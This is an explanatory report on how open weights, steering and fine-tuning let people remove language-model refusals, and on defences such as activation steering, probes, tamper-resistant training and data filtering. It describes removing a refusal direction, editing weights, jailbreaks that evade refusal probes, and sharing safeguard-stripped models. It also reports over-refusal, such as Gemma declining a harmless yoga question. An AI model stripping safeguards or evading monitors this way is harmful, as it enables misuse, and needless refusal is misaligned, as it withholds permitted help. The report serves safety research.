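A probe, which is a small classifier that runs on activations, can use v to measure how formal a text is. It multiplies each number in the activations h by the matching number in the direction v, then adds the results. For h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 1), the reading is 3 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4. Probing only requires reading the activations, while steering requires overwriting them.

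Steering uses one of two operations. The first adds a multiple of the direction:

h + a·v

With a = 2, (3, 4) becomes (3, 6) and the model writes more formally. A negative a makes it more casual. The second operation removes the part of h that lies along v, called its projection. When v has length 1, the formula is

h − (h·v)v

where h·v is the probe's reading. In the example, this gives (3, 4) − 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 0).

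Adding v shifts every input's reading along v by the same amount, so a formal text still has a higher reading than a casual one. Removing v sets the reading to zero for every input, so the next layer can no longer use that direction to distinguish the two.

Software has to repeat either operation as the model runs, and the effect ends when the software stops. Someone with the weights can make some of these changes permanent, because the weights produce the activations. In the two-number model, setting every weight that feeds the second number to zero has the same effect as removing v each time. The altered copy then behaves that way on any computer, without extra software.

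A direction also reflects any unintended systematic differences between the two sets of examples used to compute it. If the formal letters were also longer than the casual messages, v would partly represent length, and steering along it would make the model wordier as well as more formal.

### Refusal as a direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that refusals in the open chat models of the time depended largely on one direction in the models' activations. They tested 13 models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights, including several versions of Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The models stopped refusing most harmful requests when the researchers removed this direction, and refused even harmless requests when they added it. For example, Gemma 7B declined a request for three ways that yoga benefits physical health because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

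The team also made the removal permanent by editing the weights. Of 159 harmful test requests, the altered Qwen 72B complied with 78% under its default system prompt and 79% without it. The altered Llama-2 70B complied with 63% without Meta's default system prompt but only 4% with it. That prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but the team found that its wording didn't fully explain the difference. So a host that controls the system prompt still has a defence with some models.

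The altered models lost little of their ability. Llama-3 70B solved 90.8% of school mathematics problems in one test, down from 91.2%. Only scores on a test about popular misconceptions fell consistently, by between 1 and 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. The method required less than $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion weights, and it needed no training or examples of harmful answers. Someone with the weights and some programming experience could probably have repeated it. Arditi and colleagues thought their result made removing safety training only slightly easier, since fine-tuning could already remove it from a downloaded model.

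They were unsure what the direction meant, and suggested that it might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. Later evidence suggests that the two are separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found a direction for each. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal but leave the harmfulness direction active, so the model answers a request that its activations still represent as harmful.

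Arditi and colleagues also found that, in a small Qwen model, a jailbreak made only of extra prompt text lowered activation along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request. This was one jailbreak on one model, but it suggests that a prompt can sometimes indirectly produce the same effect as steering.

#### More than one direction

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions that control refusal in the newer Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They also found cones of these directions, meaning sets in which any mixture of a few basic directions also controls refusal.

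Two directions at right angles may not be independent, because a change along one can alter how later layers respond to the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore counted directions as independent only if intervening on one left the other's effect unchanged, and they still found more than one independent direction. Their directions also had smaller side effects than the older kind, reducing the loss in accuracy on the test of popular misconceptions by 40% on average.

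*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. But steering along any of these directions produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core that all the refusals share, plus features specific to each kind that shape the wording.

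The 2024 claim oversimplified how refusal works, but it identified a real weakness. Even if a model has many directions for refusal, an attacker needs only one that switches off enough of the refusal behavior.

### Steering that weakens refusals by accident

Most people who steer a model are not trying to change its refusals, but they can still weaken them if the trait they want to change overlaps with refusal. Suppose that refusal is the direction r = (0.8, 0.6) in the two-number model. For h = (3, 4), the refusal reading is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8. A business that wants a more casual chatbot subtracts 2v, which changes the activations to (3, 2). This lowers the formality reading from 4 to 2, as intended, but it also lowers the refusal reading from 4.8 to 3.6.

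In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in six open-weight models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights. They steered each model toward traits such as openness or a tendency to flatter, then gave it 100 harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreaks. Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the share of requests that the model answered by less than 15 percentage points. But steering Qwen 14B toward a trait labelled self-awareness raised the share it answered from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%. Across all the tests, the changes ranged from a 50-point fall to a 57-point rise.

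A trait's name did not reliably predict the effect of steering toward it. Steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights, for example, made models refuse more often, including when the request was harmless. The trait's overlap with the refusal direction predicted the effect much better. For the jailbreak with the clearest results, this overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation between traits in five of the six models. The smallest model showed no such relationship.

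The obvious repair is to remove the overlap from the steering direction before using it. In the example, this turns v into (−0.48, 0.64). Subtracting twice that from h leaves the refusal reading at 4.8, but formality falls only to 2.72 instead of 2, so the business gets less of the change it wanted. When Li and colleagues tried this, it reduced steering's effect on jailbreak success by only about 15–25% in the five larger models. Overlap with a single direction therefore predicts the damage well but accounts for less than half of it. The team suggests that steering may also disturb other refusal directions, and that later layers may rebuild the part that was removed.

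Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured a wider range of side effects. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, aiming to reduce invented facts, social bias or refusals, and tracked 18 datasets in nine areas of safety. Their measure of side effects is

√( (1/n) Σ (score after − score before)² )

where the sum covers the n datasets that the steering was not meant to change. If three of these scores moved by 0, 3 and 6 points, the result would be √15, or about 3.9. Squaring makes one large shift count for more than several small ones.

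An honest customer can make a model less safe by steering it for a harmless purpose. Steering Llama-3.1-8B to stop it from contradicting text supplied by the user left it partly jailbroken, far more openly biased and worse at judging simple moral dilemmas. This happened even when the software steered only on selected prompts. Steering models to stop them from inventing facts also shifted their political answers, by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals in a similar way, so both levels of access carry this risk.

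The same tests also measured the side effects of using steering to remove refusals. Of the three aims, removing refusals worked best. On the two larger models, the two strongest methods closed more than half of the gap between the model's normal behavior and complete compliance, while no method closed even 20% of the gap on bias. The most consistent side effect of removing refusals was that models treated users worse, for example by flattering them. Across the whole benchmark, scores for such social behaviors fell by up to 76%, and removing refusals cut scores on everyday morality by up to 26%. But reasoning scores changed by less than 2%, so these side effects would probably matter little to a misuser who wants technical help. Siu and colleagues tested only small models and warn that results depend on the combination of method, model and aim.

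### Defences that use activations

A host can use steering to block jailbreaks by adding a direction that makes the model refuse. Adding it to every request blocks almost all jailbreaks but makes the model nearly useless. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *AlphaSteer*. Steering blocked every jailbreak they tried, but on a set of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, the share the model answered fell from 92% to 4%.

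Their alternative makes the size of the push depend on the request:

h + λΔh

Here λ sets the steering strength, and Δ is a learned matrix that turns the activations h into a steering direction. Δ is trained so that Δh is close to zero for ordinary requests and close to the refusal direction for malicious ones. Suppose ordinary requests produce activations such as (3, 0) and (5, 0), while malicious ones produce (3, 1). If Δ ignores the first number and multiplies the refusal direction by the second, Δh is zero for the ordinary requests and the full refusal direction for the malicious ones.

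Sheng and colleagues tested seven kinds of published jailbreak on three open-weight models. The usefulness score in the table is the average of four tests, which cover mathematics, general instructions and safe questions that sound dangerous.

| Model | Jailbreaks blocked: original | Always steering | AlphaSteer | Usefulness: original | Always steering | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
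| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 100% | 91.9% | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 100% | 97.3% | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

These gains are large and have few drawbacks, but the defence was weaker than average against one kind of jailbreak, which still succeeded in 37% of attempts on Llama. The jailbreaks were also older than the defence, so their creators could not have designed them to get around it. AlphaSteer's performance on larger models, or on models trained to reason at length, is still unknown. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could reverse the method to make jailbreaks easier.

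#### Monitors that read activations

A host can also use a probe to monitor activations for signs of misuse without changing them. The model computes its activations anyway, so a simple probe adds very little computation. Goodfire, which builds tools for studying how models work internally, reported that its first tests of such classifiers suggested they were faster and cheaper than prompting or fine-tuning a model to do the same job. One of its example classifiers used only three features of Llama 3.1 8B's activations.

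Harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in a model's activations, so a jailbreak could suppress refusal without suppressing the sign of harm. A monitor that probes for refusal would miss such an attack, but one that probes for harmfulness could catch it. A user with prompt-only access would then need a jailbreak that evades both the probe and the safety training.

Probes also make mistakes, some of them serious. Sheng and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with an earlier method that reads the activations and triggers a refusal only when a request looks malicious. The earlier method blocked more jailbreaks than the unprotected models did, but it also mistook mathematics problems for malicious requests and scored zero on both mathematics tests with all three models. Siu and colleagues used a similar trigger to decide when to steer. It reduced side effects when they steered to change refusals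 or invented facts, but it fired too often when they steered to reduce bias, because the test questions looked too much like the ordinary requests it was supposed to ignore. A host would need to test a monitor on the full range of its customers' normal requests as well as on attacks.

#### Training refusals that are harder to remove

AlphaSteer and monitors protect a model only while the host runs them. A model could keep some protection after it is downloaded if its training made refusal harder to remove. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, attributes part of the ease of removing refusal to how similar refusals are. Nearly all the refusals that Qi and colleagues got from Llama-2-7B-Chat began with one of two phrases. When the training examples all start the same way, they push the activations in much the same direction, and that direction comes to account for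 most of the refusal behavior.

A quantity called stable rank measures how far a set of changes spreads over different directions. It is 1 if they all share one direction and rises as they spread out. For the opening tokens of the refusals, it equals

1 / (share of refusals that use the most common opening)

The value is 1 if every refusal starts with the same token, and 4 if the most common first token accounts for a quarter of refusals.

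Labunets trained versions of a model with 1 billion weights to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between one and 16 different openings. For a fair comparison, Labunets tested each version at the first point where it refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the refusals occupied more directions, and fewer refusals disappeared when Labunets removed a single direction.

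Adding varied refusals to the training data takes little effort and doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation after the download. But the evidence comes from one very small model, and the attacker removed only one direction. Labunets did not test removing several, and considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

### Who can steer a model without its weights?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that "for now" only a model's designers can use representation engineering, unless its weights leak or are public. NDIF similarly writes in *Get Started* that ordinary commercial services let people interact with a model but not see inside it.

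Unlike those services, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research computing project, lets researchers read and change the internals of the models it hosts. The models are large and open-weight, and researchers can use them remotely for free. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B among those available. Most researchers could not afford the hardware to run that model themselves, but they can steer it through NDIF.

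Goodfire made steering a commercial product. Its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, from November 2024, described customers adjusting a model's style with a slider-like control, or giving the model a different personality for each group of users. It also advertised getting models to engage in ways they had previously been unwilling to, which could be useful to a novelist but also raises concerns about misuse. A month later, Goodfire launched Ember, a hosted API. According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, customers could search for features (the internal units that Ember let them control), edit them, see which ones were active in their own data, and save the altered versions of the model.

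Before the launch, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behavior. It also filtered customers' inputs and the model's outputs, and let safety researchers apply for access to the removed features. By February 2026 it had deprecated the API and its demonstration website.

People have used these services and Neuronpedia to steer models they didn't design and whose weights they didn't hold. This is consistent with Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's view, because they make an exception for public weights and the hosts worked with open-weight models. But the exception covers two quite different situations. Unlike someone who downloads the weights, a visitor to a hosted service needs no expensive hardware but remains subject to the host's controls.

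The claim has held up for closed models, but it describes a business decision. A developer could let customers steer a closed model on the developer's servers, much as it lets them fine-tune one. Size alone doesn't prevent this. In February 2026, Goodfire described collecting activations from a model with a trillion weights. Developers have other reasons to keep activations private, including the risk that activations might reveal information about the weights.

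A developer that offered steering would struggle to decide which directions to allow. Goodfire's approach of removing features with harmful meanings makes sense, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that it would miss many directions that weaken refusals, because a direction with an innocent label can weaken them more than one with an alarming label. The developer could instead measure how each proposed change affects refusals, and keep filtering the model's answers in case the measurement misses a harmful change.

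### What a misuser gains over fine-tuning

Someone with the right access can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning or steering. The table compares the two using research on different models from different years, so the costs give only a rough sense of scale.

| | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Under $0.20 through OpenAI's API in 2023; about $50 per job on guarded services in 2025 | Under $5 of computing for an open model with 70 billion weights in 2024 |
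| Data | As few as ten example conversations | From 12 to over 1,000 prompts, with no example answers needed in the 2024 method |
| Speed | A training job for each new version | Immediate, once someone has found a direction |
| Precision | The result is fixed until the next training job | Adjustable in strength and for each request, but with side effects |
| New knowledge | Can add some | Adds none |

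Neither method has a clear cost advantage. Both are cheap enough that lack of money would stop almost nobody who already had the necessary access.

For misuse, steering has a small advantage over fine-tuning because it doesn't require the user to write good answers to dangerous questions, and there is no file of harmful answers for a provider to find. But the 2023 tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed that a fine-tuning customer didn't need dangerous answers either.

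The larger differences are in speed and control. Someone who steers a model can try a setting, see the answer and adjust the strength immediately, without paying for another training job. Goodfire, a vendor, claimed that steering could achieve in minutes what would take months of fine-tuning, but it was comparing steering with elaborate custom projects, and removing refusals by fine-tuning never took that long. A user can also turn steering off for ordinary requests, which would make the account look less suspicious to anyone who sampled its activity.

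Fine-tuning is better than steering for a misuser who needs the model to learn something new. Goodfire recommends fine-tuning for adding knowledge, because steering only uses what the model already contains. This limit matters little to someone who wants an answer that safety training suppresses, but more to a group that wants to use specialist data to make a model better at a harmful task.

For a misuser who can already fine-tune a model, access to activations adds more convenience than new power, at least for removing refusals. The main danger of offering both is that steering can change a model's behavior after the provider has approved it, and so could get around the controls on fine-tuning. A provider that let customers steer an approved model freely would have to rely on its filters to catch what the earlier checks were meant to prevent.

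## What full possession of the weights allows

A company that lets customers retrain or steer a hosted model can still filter the model's answers, but someone who holds the weights can retrain and steer it without that check. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that a downloader can trivially switch off any filters that the developer publishes with the model.

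The holder also works unobserved, has no account to lose, and can repeat a failed attempt for the cost of a little computing time.

A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, learned that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and restored the old one. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from the hosting site Hugging Face over three million times a month. Casper and colleagues add that thousands of open-weight text models now have versions retrained to disable their safeguards, and that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

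Once someone has the weights, only safeguards built into the model still apply. A developer can limit what the model knows or try to make it hard to retrain. Casper and colleagues think enough retraining on enough data can undo any such safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make undoing it require a lot of both.

### The safety gap

Developers usually test the version of a model that they plan to release, with its refusals intact. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what such tests miss. Their safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and a copy without them. They estimate the capability as

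accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. The questions are harmless in themselves. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model goes along with, so a model that refuses everything scores zero even if it is very knowledgeable.

The team tested five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Accuracy in biology rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the altered copies complied with up to 95%. If removing the safeguards raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and largest models, the product of accuracy and compliance would rise by about 0.50 (0.55 × 0.90) for the smallest and about 0.77 (0.85 × 0.90) for the largest.

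With safeguards in place, all but one model scored below 0.05, because the larger models refused about as reliably as the smaller ones. A developer who tested only the release version would therefore have seen almost no increase in danger as the models grew. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern.

The real growth with model size may be steeper than these figures suggest. Random guessing on the test scores 25%, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so a small model that scores 55% may know very little. But Dombrowski and colleagues warn that a model may answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones, in which case their formula overstates the danger.

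### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to measure how dangerous the model could be without its refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had machine learning expertise, suitable training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They played the attacker's role using the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

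One round of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its general ability intact. The team also tried to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. They trained it to do biology research with a web browser and had it practise hacking on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles from hacking competitions.

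The researchers compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology also with those of three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They also measured the results against the "High" level in OpenAI's risk framework, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

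In biology, retraining made a large difference, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained model beat the experts' estimated score of 20%. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's own tests, it beat o3 on one, by one point, and scored lower on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

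In cybersecurity, retraining achieved very little. The retrained model scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the team had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. Someone who holds the weights can run the model as many times as they like, so they could make that many attempts when searching a copy of a program for flaws. They probably couldn't make that many against a live system without being noticed.

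According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues therefore judged that the release added only a small risk.

This was a much more demanding test than checking whether the released version refuses. The comparison with other open models was also cautious, because OpenAI retrained only its own model and so probably underestimated what the others could do. But OpenAI was assessing a product it wanted to release, and it acknowledged that its results were noisy.

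### Why the conclusion dates quickly

Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple software around gpt-oss, and they didn't try to restore the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. Later attackers may do better on all three counts and so get more out of the same weights.

The judgement about added risk goes out of date even faster, because it compares the model with whatever else was available at the time. This is the marginal-risk approach described earlier, and it can miss a large total increase when developers apply it to one release after another. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher on a biology test than the best one before it. No single release adds much, but after ten releases the best open model is 30 points better. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well.

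Open models have improved greatly since that study. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models take to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo. The research group Epoch AI, which uses a broader index of capability, reported in May that the best open models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January.

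The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the top open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

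The best open models of December 2026 are therefore comparable to closed models from earlier the same year, and all of these models are far stronger than o3. We can infer almost nothing about how dangerous the new open models are from the fact that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than o3. If the lag between closed and open models stays this short, a developer that restricts a new capability to protect the public has only a few months before people can download something similar.

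### Making refusals hard to train away

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's refusals survive retraining. In one approach, the developer simulates an attacker's retraining during safety training and adjusts the weights to make the simulated attack less effective.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which had defences of this general kind. The team used nine kinds of attack, with many settings for each. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a model that has lost its abilities is of little use to a misuser. The team then scored, from 0 to 1, how compliant, specific and convincing the models' answers to harmful requests were.

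Every model scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack against it. Llama 3 8B reached 0.88 without a special defence. The most successful defence lowered that by 0.12, but even before any attack, it cut the model's score on the general test from about 0.45 to 0.18. Preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, suggested that size offers no protection.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. The results were better when they limited the attacker to 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. Under those limits, one carefully tuned defence reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Someone who downloads the weights faces no such limits, but a customer who fine-tunes a hosted model might, if the provider screens the data and caps the training. These defences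 may therefore be more useful to companies that host models than to those that publish weights.

Developers should be wary of claims about how much retraining a defence can survive. Papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but independent testers find that the best defences last only several hundred, according to Casper and colleagues (cited by Hossain and colleagues). Attackers may not need to retrain the model at all. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that defences which leave the harmful knowledge in place also fail against simpler methods.

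### Removing the knowledge

If a model doesn't know how to do something dangerous, an attacker gains much less by removing its refusals. Developers can try to limit dangerous knowledge by unlearning, which suppresses it after the main training, or by filtering, which removes documents on the subject before training starts.

One common unlearning method pushes the model's activations toward a random direction when it processes text on the unwanted subject, while keeping them steady on other text. The suppressed knowledge is easy to restore. O'Brien and colleagues cite many studies in which at most several hundred steps of retraining undid such methods.

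To test filtering, researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter looked for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest version discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

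The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by retraining them on related scientific text. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the best protections added after training could withstand. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid the protections added after training, but it didn't restore what the filter had removed.

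The barrier is still modest in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of retraining can probably run thousands. They expect the data to be harder to obtain. The harmless substitute text they used, along with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to create. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, which would stop most amateurs but not a government.

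#### Mixed results from gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After they removed refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had no clear effect.

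This doesn't refute O'Brien and colleagues, because they tried to filter out a subject completely, and a model trained on half as much biology is still trained on a great deal of it. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of the filtering matter, and that precise comparisons are difficult because developers rarely publish those details. They think filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering. It doesn't reliably prevent general tendencies such as toxic language, which don't require specialised knowledge. It is unclear whether filtering could work in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

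#### Results from 2026

Filtering whole documents discards harmless text and can miss a dangerous passage in an otherwise safe article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest model trained on token-filtered data was no better at medicine than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Filtering also resisted retraining ten times as well as a leading unlearning method.

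In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by training the model to be worse at predicting some of the removed documents. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step that raised the loss on these medical documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering plus suppression during training |
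|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

Unlearning increased the retraining needed by less than 50% at every model size. Suppression during training tripled the retraining needed for the smallest model and multiplied it by 20 for the largest, with little damage to general ability. This trend is encouraging because the models people worry about are much larger, though nobody knows whether it continues. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the text used to train the largest model.

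Filtering alone resisted only 100,000 tokens here, compared with 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' work, but the two teams used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict the text of medical articles as well as an unfiltered model, which probably depends partly on picking up the articles' style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer factual questions. The subjects and model sizes also differed, so a developer can't use either number to predict how long filtering would protect a leading model.

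### Supplying the missing knowledge

A misuser may be able to avoid retraining a filtered model by putting the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested the models on them with and without the relevant summary. With the summary, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one, which shows that they could still read and use the facts that filtering had removed.

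Circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's activations on a chosen subject, made the models worse at using the text they were given. It worked well together with filtering, which helps protect against retraining. But no combination of defences worked when the team both retrained a model and gave it the text.

How much this matters depends on what the misuser lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may not add much. That argument is strong when the document contains a complete answer, but weaker when the misuser has a pile of technical papers and needs help to understand them, combine them or work out why an experiment failed. A model with strong general reasoning could give more of this help than the small models in these tests, and filtering one subject isn't meant to reduce general reasoning.

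The provider of a hosted model could use the same weakness to its advantage by offering a filtered model to everyone and giving only trusted users a database of the missing knowledge. Nobody can enforce that restriction once the weights are public.

### Does robustness research help misusers?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worried that alignment work increases misuse, but they exempted robustness research because it stabilises a model's behavior without giving anyone a new way to redirect it. The evidence from open weights mostly supports them. Someone who defeats a model's tamper resistance has roughly the same model they would have had without the defence. Filtering the training data makes misuse harder both for people who download the weights and for people who steal them, because every copy of the model lacks the same knowledge.

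Filtering also leaves a model open to correction, which a defence that blocked all retraining would not. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

The exemption is weaker when research creates false confidence, a possibility that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung set aside. For example, a developer that trusted the inflated figures for tamper-resistant training might publish weights it would otherwise have kept private.

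Robustness research also produces attacks, because researchers have to attack a defence to find out whether it works. Dombrowski and colleagues released their testing software publicly, as did Hossain and colleagues. Removing refusals already took few resources, so these releases probably gave misusers little they didn't have. Research on restoring filtered knowledge is more sensitive, because a misuser of a filtered model would lack that knowledge. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in outline and kept the retrained weights private, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered data as a precaution.

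## How people gain the results of access they do not have

The argument from access holds for a person working alone on one model, who cannot use a technique that requires the weights if they can only send prompts. But people also share altered models, train new models on the answers of existing ones, steal weights, and use several models together, so a misuser does not always have to apply a technique personally.

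### One person alters a model and others use it

Removing the refusals from an open-weight model requires the weights, suitable hardware and some skill. Once somebody has done it, other people need much less, because they can download the altered copy or use it through a website if somebody hosts it. The website's users only send prompts, but they get to use a model that somebody needed the weights to produce.

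*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a single platform hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Because the figure relies on labels, it probably includes near-duplicates and small models that would be of little use to a serious attacker. It also does not show how many people used the models.

Some of the altered models are very capable, though, including versions of GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model that led open models in cybersecurity this autumn. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested the unaltered model for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*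 that the model wrote working browser attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to limit it to trusted defenders in April.

It hardly matters how few people can remove a model's safeguards if one of them is willing to share the altered model. In the invented example, publishing a model raised the expected number of misuses from 2 to 100, but only if all 100 malicious users could remove the safeguards themselves. If only one of them can, and that person keeps the altered model private, the expected number is about 3, because the other 99 still succeed only 2% of the time. If that person shares it, and the others have some way to run it, the number goes back up to 100.

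The hosting platform can make sharing harder. Its policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, and in early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that the uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. But in November, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered other altered models. The policy is hard to apply because a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for crime. The platform did not explain why it had removed one model marketed for attacks and left others up. A takedown also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

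Some people have good reasons to want such a model. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, thinks free distribution creates obvious risks but agrees that these models help security professionals investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose team found the refusal direction described earlier, wants a middle course that lets people customise a model without removing all its safeguards.

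Even if most downloaders are honest, the platform has little idea which ones aren't. The Belfer Center's study of AI-assisted terrorism therefore examines possible mistakes by distributors, as well as by developers and governments.

Hardware is the main remaining obstacle. The strongest open models are far too large to run on an ordinary laptop, so an amateur would have to rent a server or find a website where someone else runs the model. The website's operator could keep logs and block users, as a developer can, but may have no interest in doing so.

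### Training a new model on another model's answers

A company that can only prompt a stronger, closed model can still reproduce some of its behavior through distillation. The company collects the closed model's answers and trains its own model to make those answers more likely, often with the same loss function as in supervised fine-tuning. Because the company has its own model's weights, it can retrain, steer or publish that model.

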